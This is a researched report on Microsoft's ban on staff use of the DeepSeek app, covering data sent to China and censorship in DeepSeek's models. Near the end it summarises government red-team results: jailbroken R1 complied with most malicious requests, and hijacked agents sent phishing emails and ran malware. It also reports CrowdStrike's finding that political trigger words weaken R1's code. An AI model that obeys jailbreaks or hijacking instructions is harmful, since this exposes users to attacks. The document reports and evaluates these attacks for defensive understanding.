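# Microsoft's ban on employee use of the DeepSeek app

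## What Brad Smith told the Senate

On 8 May 2025, Microsoft president Brad Smith told the US Senate Commerce Committee that Microsoft does not let its employees use the DeepSeek app, a chatbot from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. He cited data going back to China and content that people would associate with Chinese propaganda. At the time, Microsoft was offering one of DeepSeek's models to customers of Azure, its cloud service. Smith defended both policies in the same answer by distinguishing the app from the model.

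### The app, the model and its weights

DeepSeek became widely known outside China in January 2025. On 15 January DeepSeek (2025) announced a free chatbot app for iPhones and Android phones, which at first ran on its DeepSeek-V3 model. Later that month the company released R1, a "reasoning" model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Shibu (2025), in *Microsoft Employees Are Banned From Using This Popular AI App*, attributed the app's success to those visible steps and to a development cost far below that of its competitors. The app soon passed OpenAI's ChatGPT as the most downloaded app on the iPhone, according to Radio Free Asia's *DeepSeek warns of ‘misinformation’ about its AI chatbot amid bans* (2025). In early February it was still third among free apps in Apple's store and first in Google's (Krebs on Security, 2025).

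The model is the part of an AI chat product that generates the answers. It consists mainly of weights, which are numbers that the developer sets through training and that determine how the model responds to text. The app consists of the screen where a person types, the account, the stored chats, and the connection to a server where the model runs. When someone asks the DeepSeek app a question, the app sends the question and any attached files to DeepSeek's servers.

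DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so anyone may download them, modify the model and run it on other machines. This makes R1 an open-weight model, though Smith and the senators call it "open source". In January, days after the app surged in popularity, Microsoft began hosting R1 on Azure, which means it runs the model on its own servers for customers to use. Questions that customers ask R1 on Azure go to Microsoft's servers and don't need to go to DeepSeek.

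Microsoft had made this distinction publicly three months before the hearing. Microsoft (2025) explained to customers, in a security blog post of 13 February, how to build on R1, one of more than 1,800 models in Azure's catalogue, and then how to find and block the "consumer app" inside their own organisations. Microsoft wrote that DeepSeek runs the app on its own servers, where its practices "may not align with your organizational requirements", and added that this is often the case with consumer apps. Microsoft did not mention a rule for its own staff there.

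### The exchange with Senator Rosen

The hearing lasted a little over three hours, and DeepSeek was a side topic for most of it. Senator Ted Cruz chaired it. The other witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave. The ban takes up one question and one answer in the official printed record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

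Jacky Rosen, a Democrat from Nevada, began by citing two bills she had introduced. The first, from February, would prohibit DeepSeek on government devices, and the second, introduced earlier in the week of the hearing, would extend the prohibition to federal contractors. She then asked Smith how the country should approach AI models "developed in or by adversarial countries" such as China. She asked whether Americans should worry that adversaries would use AI to promote an ideology or collect sensitive data, and what Microsoft was doing about it.

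Smith replied that DeepSeek had produced two things, an open source model and an application. "At Microsoft we do not allow our employees to use the DeepSeek app," he said, adding that Microsoft had not put the app in its app store either. He attributed this to the concerns Rosen had mentioned, "data going back to China" and content that he thought "people would say were associated with Chinese propaganda". Because the model was open source, he said, Microsoft had been able to examine it and "change the code in the model". He gave the purpose of these changes as to "remove the harmful side effects". Nobody asked him what those side effects were or how Microsoft had removed them. His general advice was to "put security first and then go forward from there". Rosen thanked him, remarked that whoever owns the data controls a great deal, and asked Altman a question about antisemitism.

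Smith took his two reasons from Rosen's question. She had just named ideology and data collection, and he referred to the concerns "that you mentioned". His answer is therefore good evidence that the rule exists but weaker evidence of why Microsoft adopted it. On propaganda, he was more guarded than the headlines suggested. He predicted what people would say about the app's content and reported no finding by Microsoft. Alper, covering the hearing for Reuters, quoted the sentence without the words "I think", which makes it sound slightly firmer. In the printed text, Smith gives his reasons in the sentence about the app store. Alper and Shibu both took them to cover the staff ban too, which is surely what Smith meant, though he did not say so explicitly.

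Near the end of the hearing, Cruz asked all four witnesses how big a deal DeepSeek was. Altman, without mentioning Smith, also distinguished DeepSeek's open source model, which he considered good, from its consumer app, which had briefly overtaken ChatGPT in downloads. He expected more good open models, but said it "would be bad" if the app seemed likely to replace American ones as the default. Smith, who did not mention the ban again, placed DeepSeek "somewhere in between" a shock and a non-event. He said it was one of several Chinese start-ups Microsoft had been following and had some 200 employees, almost all of them no more than four years out of university.

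In written follow-up questions, Rosen claimed that experts had been able to find security gaps in DeepSeek's platform because it is an open-source model. This confuses the app with the model, which Smith had separated. NowSecure, the mobile security firm whose warning Krebs on Security had reported in February, found its problems by taking apart the iPhone app, which did not require R1's published weights. Rosen then asked how Congress could protect Americans from future models, open source or not, that come from entities affiliated with foreign adversaries and may put users' data at risk. She also asked whether federal or commercial users could safely use models from companies in adversarial nations.

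Microsoft answered the question about Congress only by referring her to the answer below, which begins, "There is a clear demand for this technology." Microsoft added that businesses will want to choose among many kinds of model and should use them "in a trusted and safe environment". For sensitive data or high-risk uses, it suggested red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), automated assessments and in-depth security reviews. It encouraged customers to read the documentation, switch on safeguards such as content filters, and run their own evaluations. This list closely follows Microsoft's February blog post about its checks on R1, so the company was in effect recommending to everyone the procedure it said it had applied to DeepSeek's model.

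In its written answer, Microsoft proposed no prohibition and mentioned neither DeepSeek nor the rule for its own staff. There is no contradiction with Smith's testimony as long as the subject is a model that customers can run on a server they choose. But Rosen had asked about models "whether they're open source or not". If a developer keeps its weights private and offers the model only through its own servers, customers' questions go to the developer however thoroughly they test the answers. The DeepSeek app also sends questions to its developer, and Microsoft's written answer offers little for this situation beyond the phrase about a trusted environment.

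### The ban and the race for adoption

Smith's prepared testimony, *Winning the AI race*, did not mention the ban and named DeepSeek only once, in a list of companies that make AI models. Smith focused on adoption, telling Cruz that the "number-one factor" in the contest between the United States and China would be whose technology the rest of the world adopts most broadly. By his figures, 18 percent of the world's people live in China, 4 percent in the United States and 78 percent elsewhere. He cited Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, as a precedent, saying that whoever gets there first "will be difficult to supplant". *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) lists this reply among the key moments of the hearing, but not the remark about DeepSeek.

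Smith argued that other countries will use American AI only if they trust it, and that China has been unable to match America's reputation for trustworthy technology. He also told the Senate that Microsoft does not let its employees use the DeepSeek app, which served as an example of his point about trust.

Offering R1 on Azure fits less easily with Smith's testimony. Senator Ted Budd had worried earlier in the hearing that developers, particularly in poorer countries, might build their products on Chinese open models, and Microsoft was making one of those models easier to build on. Smith's testimony suggests a reply, although he did not give it. He described AI as a stack of three layers: infrastructure such as data centres and chips, a platform layer that includes the models, and applications. A customer who uses R1 on Azure runs a Chinese model on American infrastructure and remains a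 Microsoft customer, while a person who uses the DeepSeek app gets the whole service from a Chinese supplier. If adoption of the whole stack decides the race, hosting R1 gives up much less than losing users to the app would. This reply does not address whether the world's developers should be learning to build on R1 at all.

### What Microsoft did not disclose

Smith's thirteen-word sentence about employees leaves most of the policy unknown. He did not say when the ban began. Shibu reported that no Microsoft executive had spoken about it publicly before, so it may have been months old or recent. Smith also did not say whether "the DeepSeek app" includes the website or DeepSeek's programming interface, which lets developers' software send questions to the same servers. Nor did he say whether the rule applies to employees' personal phones or makes exceptions, such as for security staff who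 need to examine the app. Microsoft's written answers to Rosen, due three weeks after the hearing, did not resolve any of these questions.

Smith also did not tell the senators how Microsoft enforces the ban. Microsoft has the means to do so. In February it had advertised a product that lets employers see which AI apps their staff use and block the ones they disapprove of, and another that stops people from pasting sensitive text into the DeepSeek app. Smith did not say that Microsoft uses either on its own employees. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Microsoft Bans Employees From Using ‘Chinese Propaganda’ Chatbot* reported that Smith told the senators Microsoft blocks the app on all its devices and has "stripped" it from the company's store. His testimony included neither claim. He said that Microsoft does not allow its employees to use the app and had not put it in its store.

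Smith's statement about the store may also mean less than it seems to. The Microsoft Store supplies software for Windows computers, and DeepSeek had announced its app only for Apple's store, Google Play and other Android markets. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, likewise lists a website, an Android app and an iPhone app. Kaspersky's *Trojans masquerading as DeepSeek and Grok clients*, which warns about criminals offering fake DeepSeek installers for Windows, says no genuine one exists. Shibu looked in the store the day after the hearing and found no DeepSeek app. Its absence is equally consistent with Microsoft refusing the app and with DeepSeek never submitting one. Either way, Windows users could still open DeepSeek's website in a browser.

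### Copilot and the rival chatbots

Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, competes with DeepSeek's free one, so a critic could object that security was a pretext for keeping out a competitor. The staff ban is weak evidence for this, since DeepSeek could lose at most Microsoft's own employees as users. Microsoft's app store is a better place to look for evidence, because Microsoft put the store's audience at more than 250 million people a month, and a company determined to protect Copilot could use that position against every rival.

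Microsoft did not keep all rival AI chat apps out of its store. In February 2025 Microsoft (2025) was promoting ChatGPT as an app available for all Windows devices "exclusively through the Microsoft Store". ChatGPT is an imperfect example, because Copilot runs largely on OpenAI's models and the two companies are close partners. Perplexity, an independent AI search and chat service, is a better one. On 5 June, four weeks after the hearing, Microsoft (2025) named Perplexity among the partners that had joined the store since the previous December. In December 2025 Microsoft (2025) gave its award for the best AI assistant in the store jointly to Perplexity and ChatGPT.

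A chatbot's absence from the store proves little. Neowin's *One of Microsoft's biggest rivals has been struggling*, written some time after the hearing, notes that the store had no desktop app for Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic, even though Microsoft's own coding assistant offers Claude models. Microsoft likewise offers DeepSeek's model but not its app, yet nobody has attributed Claude's absence to propaganda or to data going to China.

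Microsoft also did not exclude apps from its store simply for being Chinese. In the June post it announced that Manus, an AI agent from a start-up founded in China, was coming to the store, and it illustrated a new feature with the product page of CapCut, a video editor owned by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. Microsoft's *2025 in review* (2025) reports that it worked with the Chinese firm Tencent to add apps such as Rednote to the store's catalogue in China. These examples are evidence against a blanket hostility to Chinese competitors. They are harder to reconcile with Smith's explanation, because a worry about data going back to China would seem to call for close scrutiny of some of these apps as well. Microsoft may have scrutinized them and been satisfied, since the companies may handle data quite differently, but it has not said whether it did.

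A narrower objection remains, which is that the line Smith drew on security grounds also suits Microsoft's business. Microsoft earns money when customers run R1 on Azure but nothing when they use DeepSeek's free app, and it sells tools that other employers use to block that app. Smith's testimony doesn't make it possible to separate the two motives. Shibu noted that NASA and the US Navy had already blocked the app for their own staff. Neither sells a chatbot, so their bans are some evidence that an employer could block the app without a commercial motive.

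## Data sent to China through the app

Smith's phrase "data going back to China" covers three risks that people often confuse. The Chinese state might obtain what users type. DeepSeek might protect it badly, letting criminals or other governments get it. And text that an employee pastes into any outside chatbot, Chinese or not, leaves the employer's control. The distinction matters because DeepSeek would still be subject to Chinese law even if it fixed poor security.

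### What happens to a pasted contract

As of early February 2025, the DeepSeek iPhone app sent data before the user typed anything. NowSecure (2025) ran the app on real iPhones and inspected its traffic. On first launch, the app registered the device and sent some details, such as the language setting and operating system, without encryption. It also sent data to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by ByteDance. The tracking data that the app handled included the device's name, which on many iPhones contains the owner's name.

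These details can show who is asking. NowSecure described two people asking which elements are common in nanoparticles. One appears to be a student writing a paper. The other is using a new iPad on the network reserved for American emergency services, which makes that person a more likely target for espionage. The details add more to a short technical question than to a contract, which already reveals most of this information.

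The contract would then have gone to DeepSeek's chat server. The chat addresses that NowSecure listed all use https, so the app appears to have encrypted the text in transit. NowSecure warns in its summary of unencrypted transmission and lists prompts among the data at risk, but the unencrypted traffic it displayed was registration and device data. Encryption in transit only keeps out eavesdroppers, since DeepSeek has to decrypt the text to answer it.

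DeepSeek (2025) wrote in its privacy policy of 14 February 2025 that it stored the information it collected "in secure servers located in the People's Republic of China". The technology site BGR had already quoted the same sentence in January, although the law professor Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, describes the previous version as not stating the location. In the current policy, updated on 10 February 2026, DeepSeek (2026) writes that "we directly collect, process and store your Personal Data" in China, and has removed the word "secure" from the sentence.

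Under both versions, DeepSeek may share what users type with companies in its corporate group and with service providers. It may also share this input with law enforcement agencies and "public authorities" when it believes in good faith that certain purposes require it. Both versions list user input among the data DeepSeek uses to train its technology. In the 2026 version, DeepSeek added "foundation model training and optimization" to the tasks that other companies in its group may perform with users' data. It is unclear how much of that data is used for training. Stanford CRFM's December 2025 *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company no points for disclosing which usage data it trains on or how it notifies users.

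The retention rule did not change between the two versions. DeepSeek keeps a user's input for as long as the account exists, and can keep data longer to meet legal obligations or for business interests such as improving the service. Users can delete their chat history, but if an employee forgot to do so, the contract would stay on a server in China indefinitely.

### What Chinese law can require

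The company that runs the app has its registered address in China, so it is subject to China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. Article 7, as translated in Tanner's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017), requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" and to protect any secrets of that work they know of. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies "demand" such help in Tanner's translation, or "request" it in the translation quoted in the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*. Article 16 allows officials to read or collect relevant files.

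Tanner reads these duties broadly. The law does not define "intelligence" or explicitly allow anyone to refuse. It provides for punishing people who "obstruct" intelligence work but does not distinguish obstruction from failure to help. American companies can also receive secret demands for data, but Tanner points out that many have challenged them in federal court, while the Chinese law sets out no procedure for stopping an improper demand.

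Jeremy Daum, writing for the website China Law Translate in 2024, doubted that Article 7 was meant to make anyone actively gather or share information. He noted that the article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and that the words "according to law" may bring in other statutes, including China's law on personal information. He thought the law was concerned mainly with foreign-backed threats to national security, but accepted that a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist. An employer deciding whether to let a contract be sent outside the company therefore faces much the same risk under either reading.

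Lawyers also disagree about whether the law applies to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Huawei's lawyers argued in 2018 that it does not. The question was important for Huawei but hardly matters for the DeepSeek app, which a company in China runs on servers in China.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry said on 24 April 2025 that the government does not ask companies to collect data illegally. It was responding to findings by South Korea's privacy regulator, according to a Reuters report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*. The statement does not address the concern about the Intelligence Law. A demand under that law would be legal in China, and DeepSeek already holds the chats, so officials would not need it to collect anything new.

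It is unclear whether officials have ever made such a demand. In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party alleged that DeepSeek sends American users' data directly to the party. According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), the committee based this on back-end infrastructure connected to China Mobile, which the US government lists as a Chinese military company. The connection is evidence of a way the state could get the data. It doesn't show that an official has read or used anyone's chats, and neither the security researchers nor the South Korean regulator reported a case of this.

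Their silence is weak evidence, though, because researchers outside DeepSeek can see which servers receive data but not what the company later hands over, and the law's secrecy clause would discourage it from telling anyone. Christakis also found, a year after R1's release, that DeepSeek had not been open about possible access by Chinese authorities. An employer can reasonably ban the app because of what Chinese officials could obtain, without proof that they have obtained it. But Smith's phrase establishes only that data goes to China, not that espionage has occurred.

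### The open database and the iPhone app

The evidence of poor security is much more concrete. In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, identified about 30 public DeepSeek web addresses. Besides the two ports that websites normally use, they looked for other open ports, which are numbered channels through which a server accepts connections. Within minutes they found two more, which led to a database that required no password.

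A simple command listed the database's tables. One held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Wiz did not run more intrusive commands and told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. Until then, a stranger with ordinary skills could have read some users' chats, whether or not the Chinese state was involved. Wiz did not report whether anyone else had accessed the database before it did.

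NowSecure reported many findings about the iPhone app, but most were less alarming. The app used an outdated encryption method, 3DES, with the key written into the app, where anyone who takes the app apart can find it. NowSecure traced the data protected this way and found that it was a user ID. It also recovered a username, a password and encryption keys from a file on the phone, though an attacker would generally need to have the unlocked phone. The developers had also switched off an iPhone safeguard that stops apps from sending data unencrypted.

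NowSecure had not analysed the Android app, and its post about the study also advertises the app testing it sells. However, it described its method in detail and published the script it used to watch the app decrypt data, so other researchers could check that part of the work. It also acknowledged that many apps collect similar data about their users' devices.

It is hard to establish how much DeepSeek has since fixed. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reported in April that the company had addressed several vulnerabilities criticised in the foreign press. It did not say which ones, so they may or may not include the iPhone flaws. The University of Alberta's *DeepSeek*, an undated assessment, found no public record of regular third-party security audits.

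Some later studies of DeepSeek did not test the app. Stanford's review in December 2025 covered the company's disclosures. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published security tests in October 2025, but, as Christakis explains, it ran the model's weights on local machines. Its results therefore apply to the model and do not show how DeepSeek protects stored chats.

### The South Korean investigation

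South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission could examine DeepSeek's data transfers abroad in more detail than outside researchers could, because DeepSeek gave it documents about them. DeepSeek launched its service in South Korea on 15 January 2025. On the evening of 15 February, its apps disappeared from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's app stores, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). DeepSeek had agreed to pause downloads while it worked with the regulator.

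The commission announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking for consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. One of the Chinese companies, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, the ByteDance affiliate that operates Volcengine, had received the text of users' prompts and information about their devices. A contract that a Korean employee pasted into the app that month could therefore have reached a second Chinese company.

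DeepSeek told the commission that it used Volcano's cloud services to improve security and the user experience. The commission replied that this did not require sending whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April. These findings apply to users in South Korea. They make it plausible that DeepSeek treated prompts from other countries the same way, but do not prove it.

Radio Free Asia reported the commission's estimate that the transfers may have affected about 1.5 million users, in a month when the service had roughly 50,000 users a day. Multiplying 50,000 by 30 days gives 1.5 million. If the commission calculated it this way, it counted people who returned daily up to 30 times, and the number of individuals was far smaller.

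DeepSeek made several changes during the investigation. On 17 March it introduced a setting that lets users keep their prompts out of training. It also added age checks, because it had no way to verify its claim that it did not collect data from children under 14. It deleted a clause from its privacy policy about recording users' keystroke patterns and rhythms. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the company said it had never collected this information anywhere and had included the clause prematurely.

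Downloads resumed on 28 April, ten days before Smith testified. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that the revised policy named the four foreign recipients and let Korean users refuse the transfers. The commission could not yet confirm that the prompts already sent to Volcano had been deleted. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

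The commission wanted a legal basis for the transfers, proper disclosure and the deletion of prompts that DeepSeek should not have passed on. It did not require DeepSeek to move its servers out of China, so DeepSeek could satisfy a foreign privacy regulator while barely addressing Smith's stated concern.

### Other chatbots, and R1 on other servers

Some of the danger to the contract exists with any outside chatbot. Nam Seok, who led the South Korean investigation, noted that ChatGPT also transfers data abroad, and that DeepSeek's fault was failing to inform users or get their permission. An employee who uses a personal account with such a chatbot gives a copy of the contract to a company that may store it, train on it or lose it to hackers. The employee also controls the privacy settings, so the employer can't easily check them. An employer worried only about these risks would restrict all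 such accounts, perhaps while supplying an approved chatbot under an agreement with its provider, and would have no reason to single out DeepSeek.

The open database was a good reason to single out DeepSeek in early 2025, but that reason weakens if the company improves its security. Possible access by the Chinese state is a longer-term risk, and it applies to any chatbot whose operator keeps users' data in China. Of the three risks, it best explains a lasting ban, but there is the least direct evidence that it has caused harm.

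All of this concerns text that reaches DeepSeek's servers, and running R1 elsewhere keeps text off those servers. The computer running R1 converts the text into numbers and uses the model's weights to calculate a reply piece by piece, none of which requires contact with DeepSeek. A customer who uses R1 on Azure depends instead on Microsoft's security and the laws that bind Microsoft. A company that runs R1 on its own machines need not send its text to anyone. In a February 2025 post urging organisations to remove the app, NowSecure recommended both options and named Microsoft as one possible host.

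This holds as long as the software around the weights is trustworthy. Christakis cites a warning from the security firm HiddenLayer that R1's official configuration requires a setting that allows arbitrary Python code to run, which could in principle send data out. Another firm, Protect AI, found no vulnerabilities in the official weights but did find unsafe variants of DeepSeek models, some of which could run arbitrary code when loaded. A careful host can inspect the code and block outgoing connections, but these measures don't change R1's answers. NowSecure warned that the censorship built into the model would remain on any server unless someone altered the model.

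## Propaganda in the answers and the model on Azure

Smith described propaganda as a problem with the app and the model as something Microsoft could fix. But researchers who ran R1 outside DeepSeek's servers found that most of the political censorship is in the model itself. Moving R1 to Azure therefore does much less to reduce propaganda than to keep data from going to China.

### The filter and the weights

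Either a filter or the model's weights can censor an answer in the DeepSeek app. The filter is separate software on DeepSeek's servers that monitors users' questions and the model's replies. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), it interrupts or overwrites replies on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and Taiwan's political status. DeepSeek did not publish the filter with R1, so it is absent when another company hosts the model. But if DeepSeek trained R1 to give the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, that training is in the weights, and every downloaded copy will give the same position.

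Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found signs of censorship both by a filter outside the model and by the model itself. In February and March 2025 they used DeepSeek's programming interface to ask R1 to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. Four prompts produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which suggests an outside filter, and eight produced an empty reply. For another 72 topics, about 11 percent, R1 reasoned about the subject but gave an answer with none of the prompt's key words. Twenty comparison topics, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires, produced none of these results. Counting key words is a crude test, since an answer can discuss a subject in other words. Because the prompts went through DeepSeek's servers, a hidden filter could also have caused some of the omissions.

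Tests of the published model avoid that problem. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) put 30 questions to R1 on each of 96 topics that are sensitive in China. R1 censored all 30 answers on 66 of the topics, and two-thirds of its answers on the Great Leap Forward, one of the least censored topics. These rates don't describe ordinary questions about China, because the researchers drew the topics from material that China censors.

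The researchers also collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored but that three other models did not flag as unsafe. R1 refused to answer only 2.7 percent of them. It answered the rest with stock statements favourable to China, such as the claim that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times". Smith's word "propaganda" describes these answers better than "censorship" does. When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 censored nearly all of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi.

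The full R1 model was itself censored, though early users could easily have thought that only the app was. DeepSeek also released smaller "distilled" models, made by training other developers' models on R1's answers, which run on an ordinary laptop. Fortune (2025) tried one on a MacBook and found that it discussed the Tiananmen massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs. It refused to answer when asked whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump. Naseh and colleagues found that six distilled models censored at most 0.3 percent of the prompts censored by the full R1, which is the version Microsoft put on Azure.

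A developer's own website can even give more balanced answers than its downloaded model. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, compared the two for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The downloaded version kept close to Chinese government narratives. The website, which could search the internet, gave balanced answers on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy and cited sources such as Human Rights Watch. It also cut off some other answers partway through. Although Kimi is a different model from DeepSeek, the comparison shows that hosting a model elsewhere can remove a useful search tool as well as a filter.

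### From R1 to MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft added R1 to Azure on 29 January 2025 (China Daily, 2025). In its announcement, Microsoft wrote that the model had "undergone rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". Foley (2025), in *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*, also listed security scanning among the safeguards. In March, Microsoft described the scanning as a check for malware, backdoors and tampering, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*.

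None of these safeguards removes propaganda. A malware scan looks for malicious code in a model's files. Azure's content filter, which is on by default, can block harmful text but can't supply facts that R1 leaves out. Red teaming might well have revealed the censorship, but that would not have changed the model's weights. In January, Microsoft described testing R1 but did not mention altering it.

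The alteration came in April, when Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, a version of R1 with further training. Smith was surely referring to this model at the hearing the next month, though he did not name it. According to the model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft used about 460,000 training examples. About 350,000 of them, in several languages, covered topics on which people had reported biased answers. The other 110,000 came from an existing dataset, Tulu 3, and dealt with safety and with requests a model should decline. According to the *MAI-DS-R1* page in Azure's catalogue, Microsoft used R1 itself to generate the reasoning and answers for both sets, so any slant in those answers could have passed into the new model.

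Microsoft tested the new model with 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 had blocked. It measured how many prompts the model answered and how relevant the answers were, on a scale from 0 to 4. MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3 percent. (Microsoft wrote in its summary that the model "blocked" 99.3 percent, evidently a slip.) R1-1776, a version of R1 that the AI search company Perplexity had retrained for the same purpose, answered as many, but its answers were less relevant. Microsoft also reported that MAI-DS-R1 reasoned about as well as R1 and, in a test with 320 queries, produced less harmful content than R1 or R1-1776.

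These results are good evidence that Microsoft removed most of the refusals and stock statements, but weaker evidence that it removed the propaganda. An answer about Xinjiang that addressed the question but played down reports of abuses would be misleading, yet it could still do well on both of Microsoft's measures.

Naseh and colleagues found that R1-1776 censored none of their roughly 10,000 prompts. But when they got the original R1 to answer the same prompts, another AI model, GPT-4.1, favoured the original's answers on factual accuracy by 58 percent to 42. An AI judge can be wrong, but the result is a reason not to treat a high response rate as proof of good answers.

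Colville and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reading answers closely. They looked for "soft propaganda", meaning answers that minimize criticism of China and emphasize official messages without refusing the question. They tested models from ten companies and found none completely free of the Chinese state's guidance, including models that companies in California and Germany had built on DeepSeek. The study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, a state body whose concerns include foreign influence campaigns, funded it.

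### What "change the code" means

Smith's phrase to the Senate Commerce Committee, "change the code in the model", loosely describes further training. Microsoft could leave R1's code unchanged because the model's answers about Taiwan depend mainly on its 671 billion weights. Those weights contain no readable instruction about Taiwan that an engineer could delete.

In further training, a computer gives the model a question, measures how far its output is from the desired answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more likely. It repeats this for hundreds of thousands of examples. Some groups have instead identified and removed the weights most closely associated with censorship, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* explains, but this method also relies on statistical associations. After using either method, developers have to test the model to find out how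 it behaves on other questions.

The difference matters because Smith said the changes were meant to "remove the harmful side effects", and a programmer can be sure that a deleted line of code is gone. Microsoft was more cautious in the model card. It said the aim was to "reduce CCP-aligned restrictions" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party) and warned that the model might retain biases from R1 and that earlier limitations remained, "including security considerations".

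Azure customers could probably still use the unaltered R1 when Smith spoke, because Microsoft listed MAI-DS-R1 as a separate model and adding it did not in itself replace R1. The evidence is firmer for DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that R1 was built on. In a paper published the same month as the hearing, Naseh and colleagues reported sending V3 on Azure the prompts that R1 had censored. V3 censored 1,344 of them, or 13 percent, mostly with stock statements favourable to China. That is far fewer than R1, but Azure was still offering a DeepSeek model that produced the kind of content Smith complained of in the app. A senator could easily have concluded from his answer that Microsoft had fixed this problem in every DeepSeek model it offered.

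It is unclear which DeepSeek models Azure offers in late 2026. Outside Azure, few people seem to use MAI-DS-R1. The *MAI DS R1* page on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models, has listed no provider since 12 December 2025. Hugging Face, where Microsoft published the weights, has shown as few as 284 downloads in a month.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested three DeepSeek models in 2025: R1, an updated version, R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September, reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the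 American ones.

The absolute numbers are less dramatic. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes a test of 190 open-ended questions. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

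These rates are far below the near-total censorship that Naseh and colleagues found, but the tests differed. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 about topics that China censors and counted refusals and stock replies. CAISI counted agreement with particular talking points, and V3.1 is a different model. In November CAISI ran a larger test in four languages. R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model it had tested, agreeing with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The questions had changed, so this figure can't be compared with those from September.

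CAISI also found security weaknesses unrelated to propaganda. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get round the models' refusals, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The testers also tried to hijack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. For a company that wants to connect R1 to its email, hijacking is probably a bigger worry than what the model writes about Taiwan. Azure's content filter might stop some of these attacks, but CAISI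 tested the models without it.

The government was hardly a neutral tester. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A US government body also decided which narratives counted as misleading. R1 was about seven months older than GPT-5, which it was compared with, although V3.1 was not.

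CAISI has since published results that suit Lutnick's message less well. In December 2025 it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. In 2025 it had found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, found that model cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. These results make it less likely that CAISI's staff just produce the findings their department wants.

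The V4 Pro evaluation covered capability and cost but not censorship or security. The later model evaluations in NIST's list of CAISI publications cover Z.ai, another Chinese developer. CAISI's published evidence on propaganda in DeepSeek's models therefore dates from 2025, and the level of censorship may have changed in the company's newer models.

### Code written for Tibet

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2025, reported that politically sensitive words in a prompt can also affect the security of the code R1 writes. Researchers ran the full R1 without any outside filter and gave it 50 programming tasks. They added phrases to the instructions that made no difference to the task, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet". With 121 combinations of phrases and five attempts at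 each task, every model they tested received 30,250 prompts. Another AI model graded the security of the code. In a sample of 85 replies that a person had also graded, it was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

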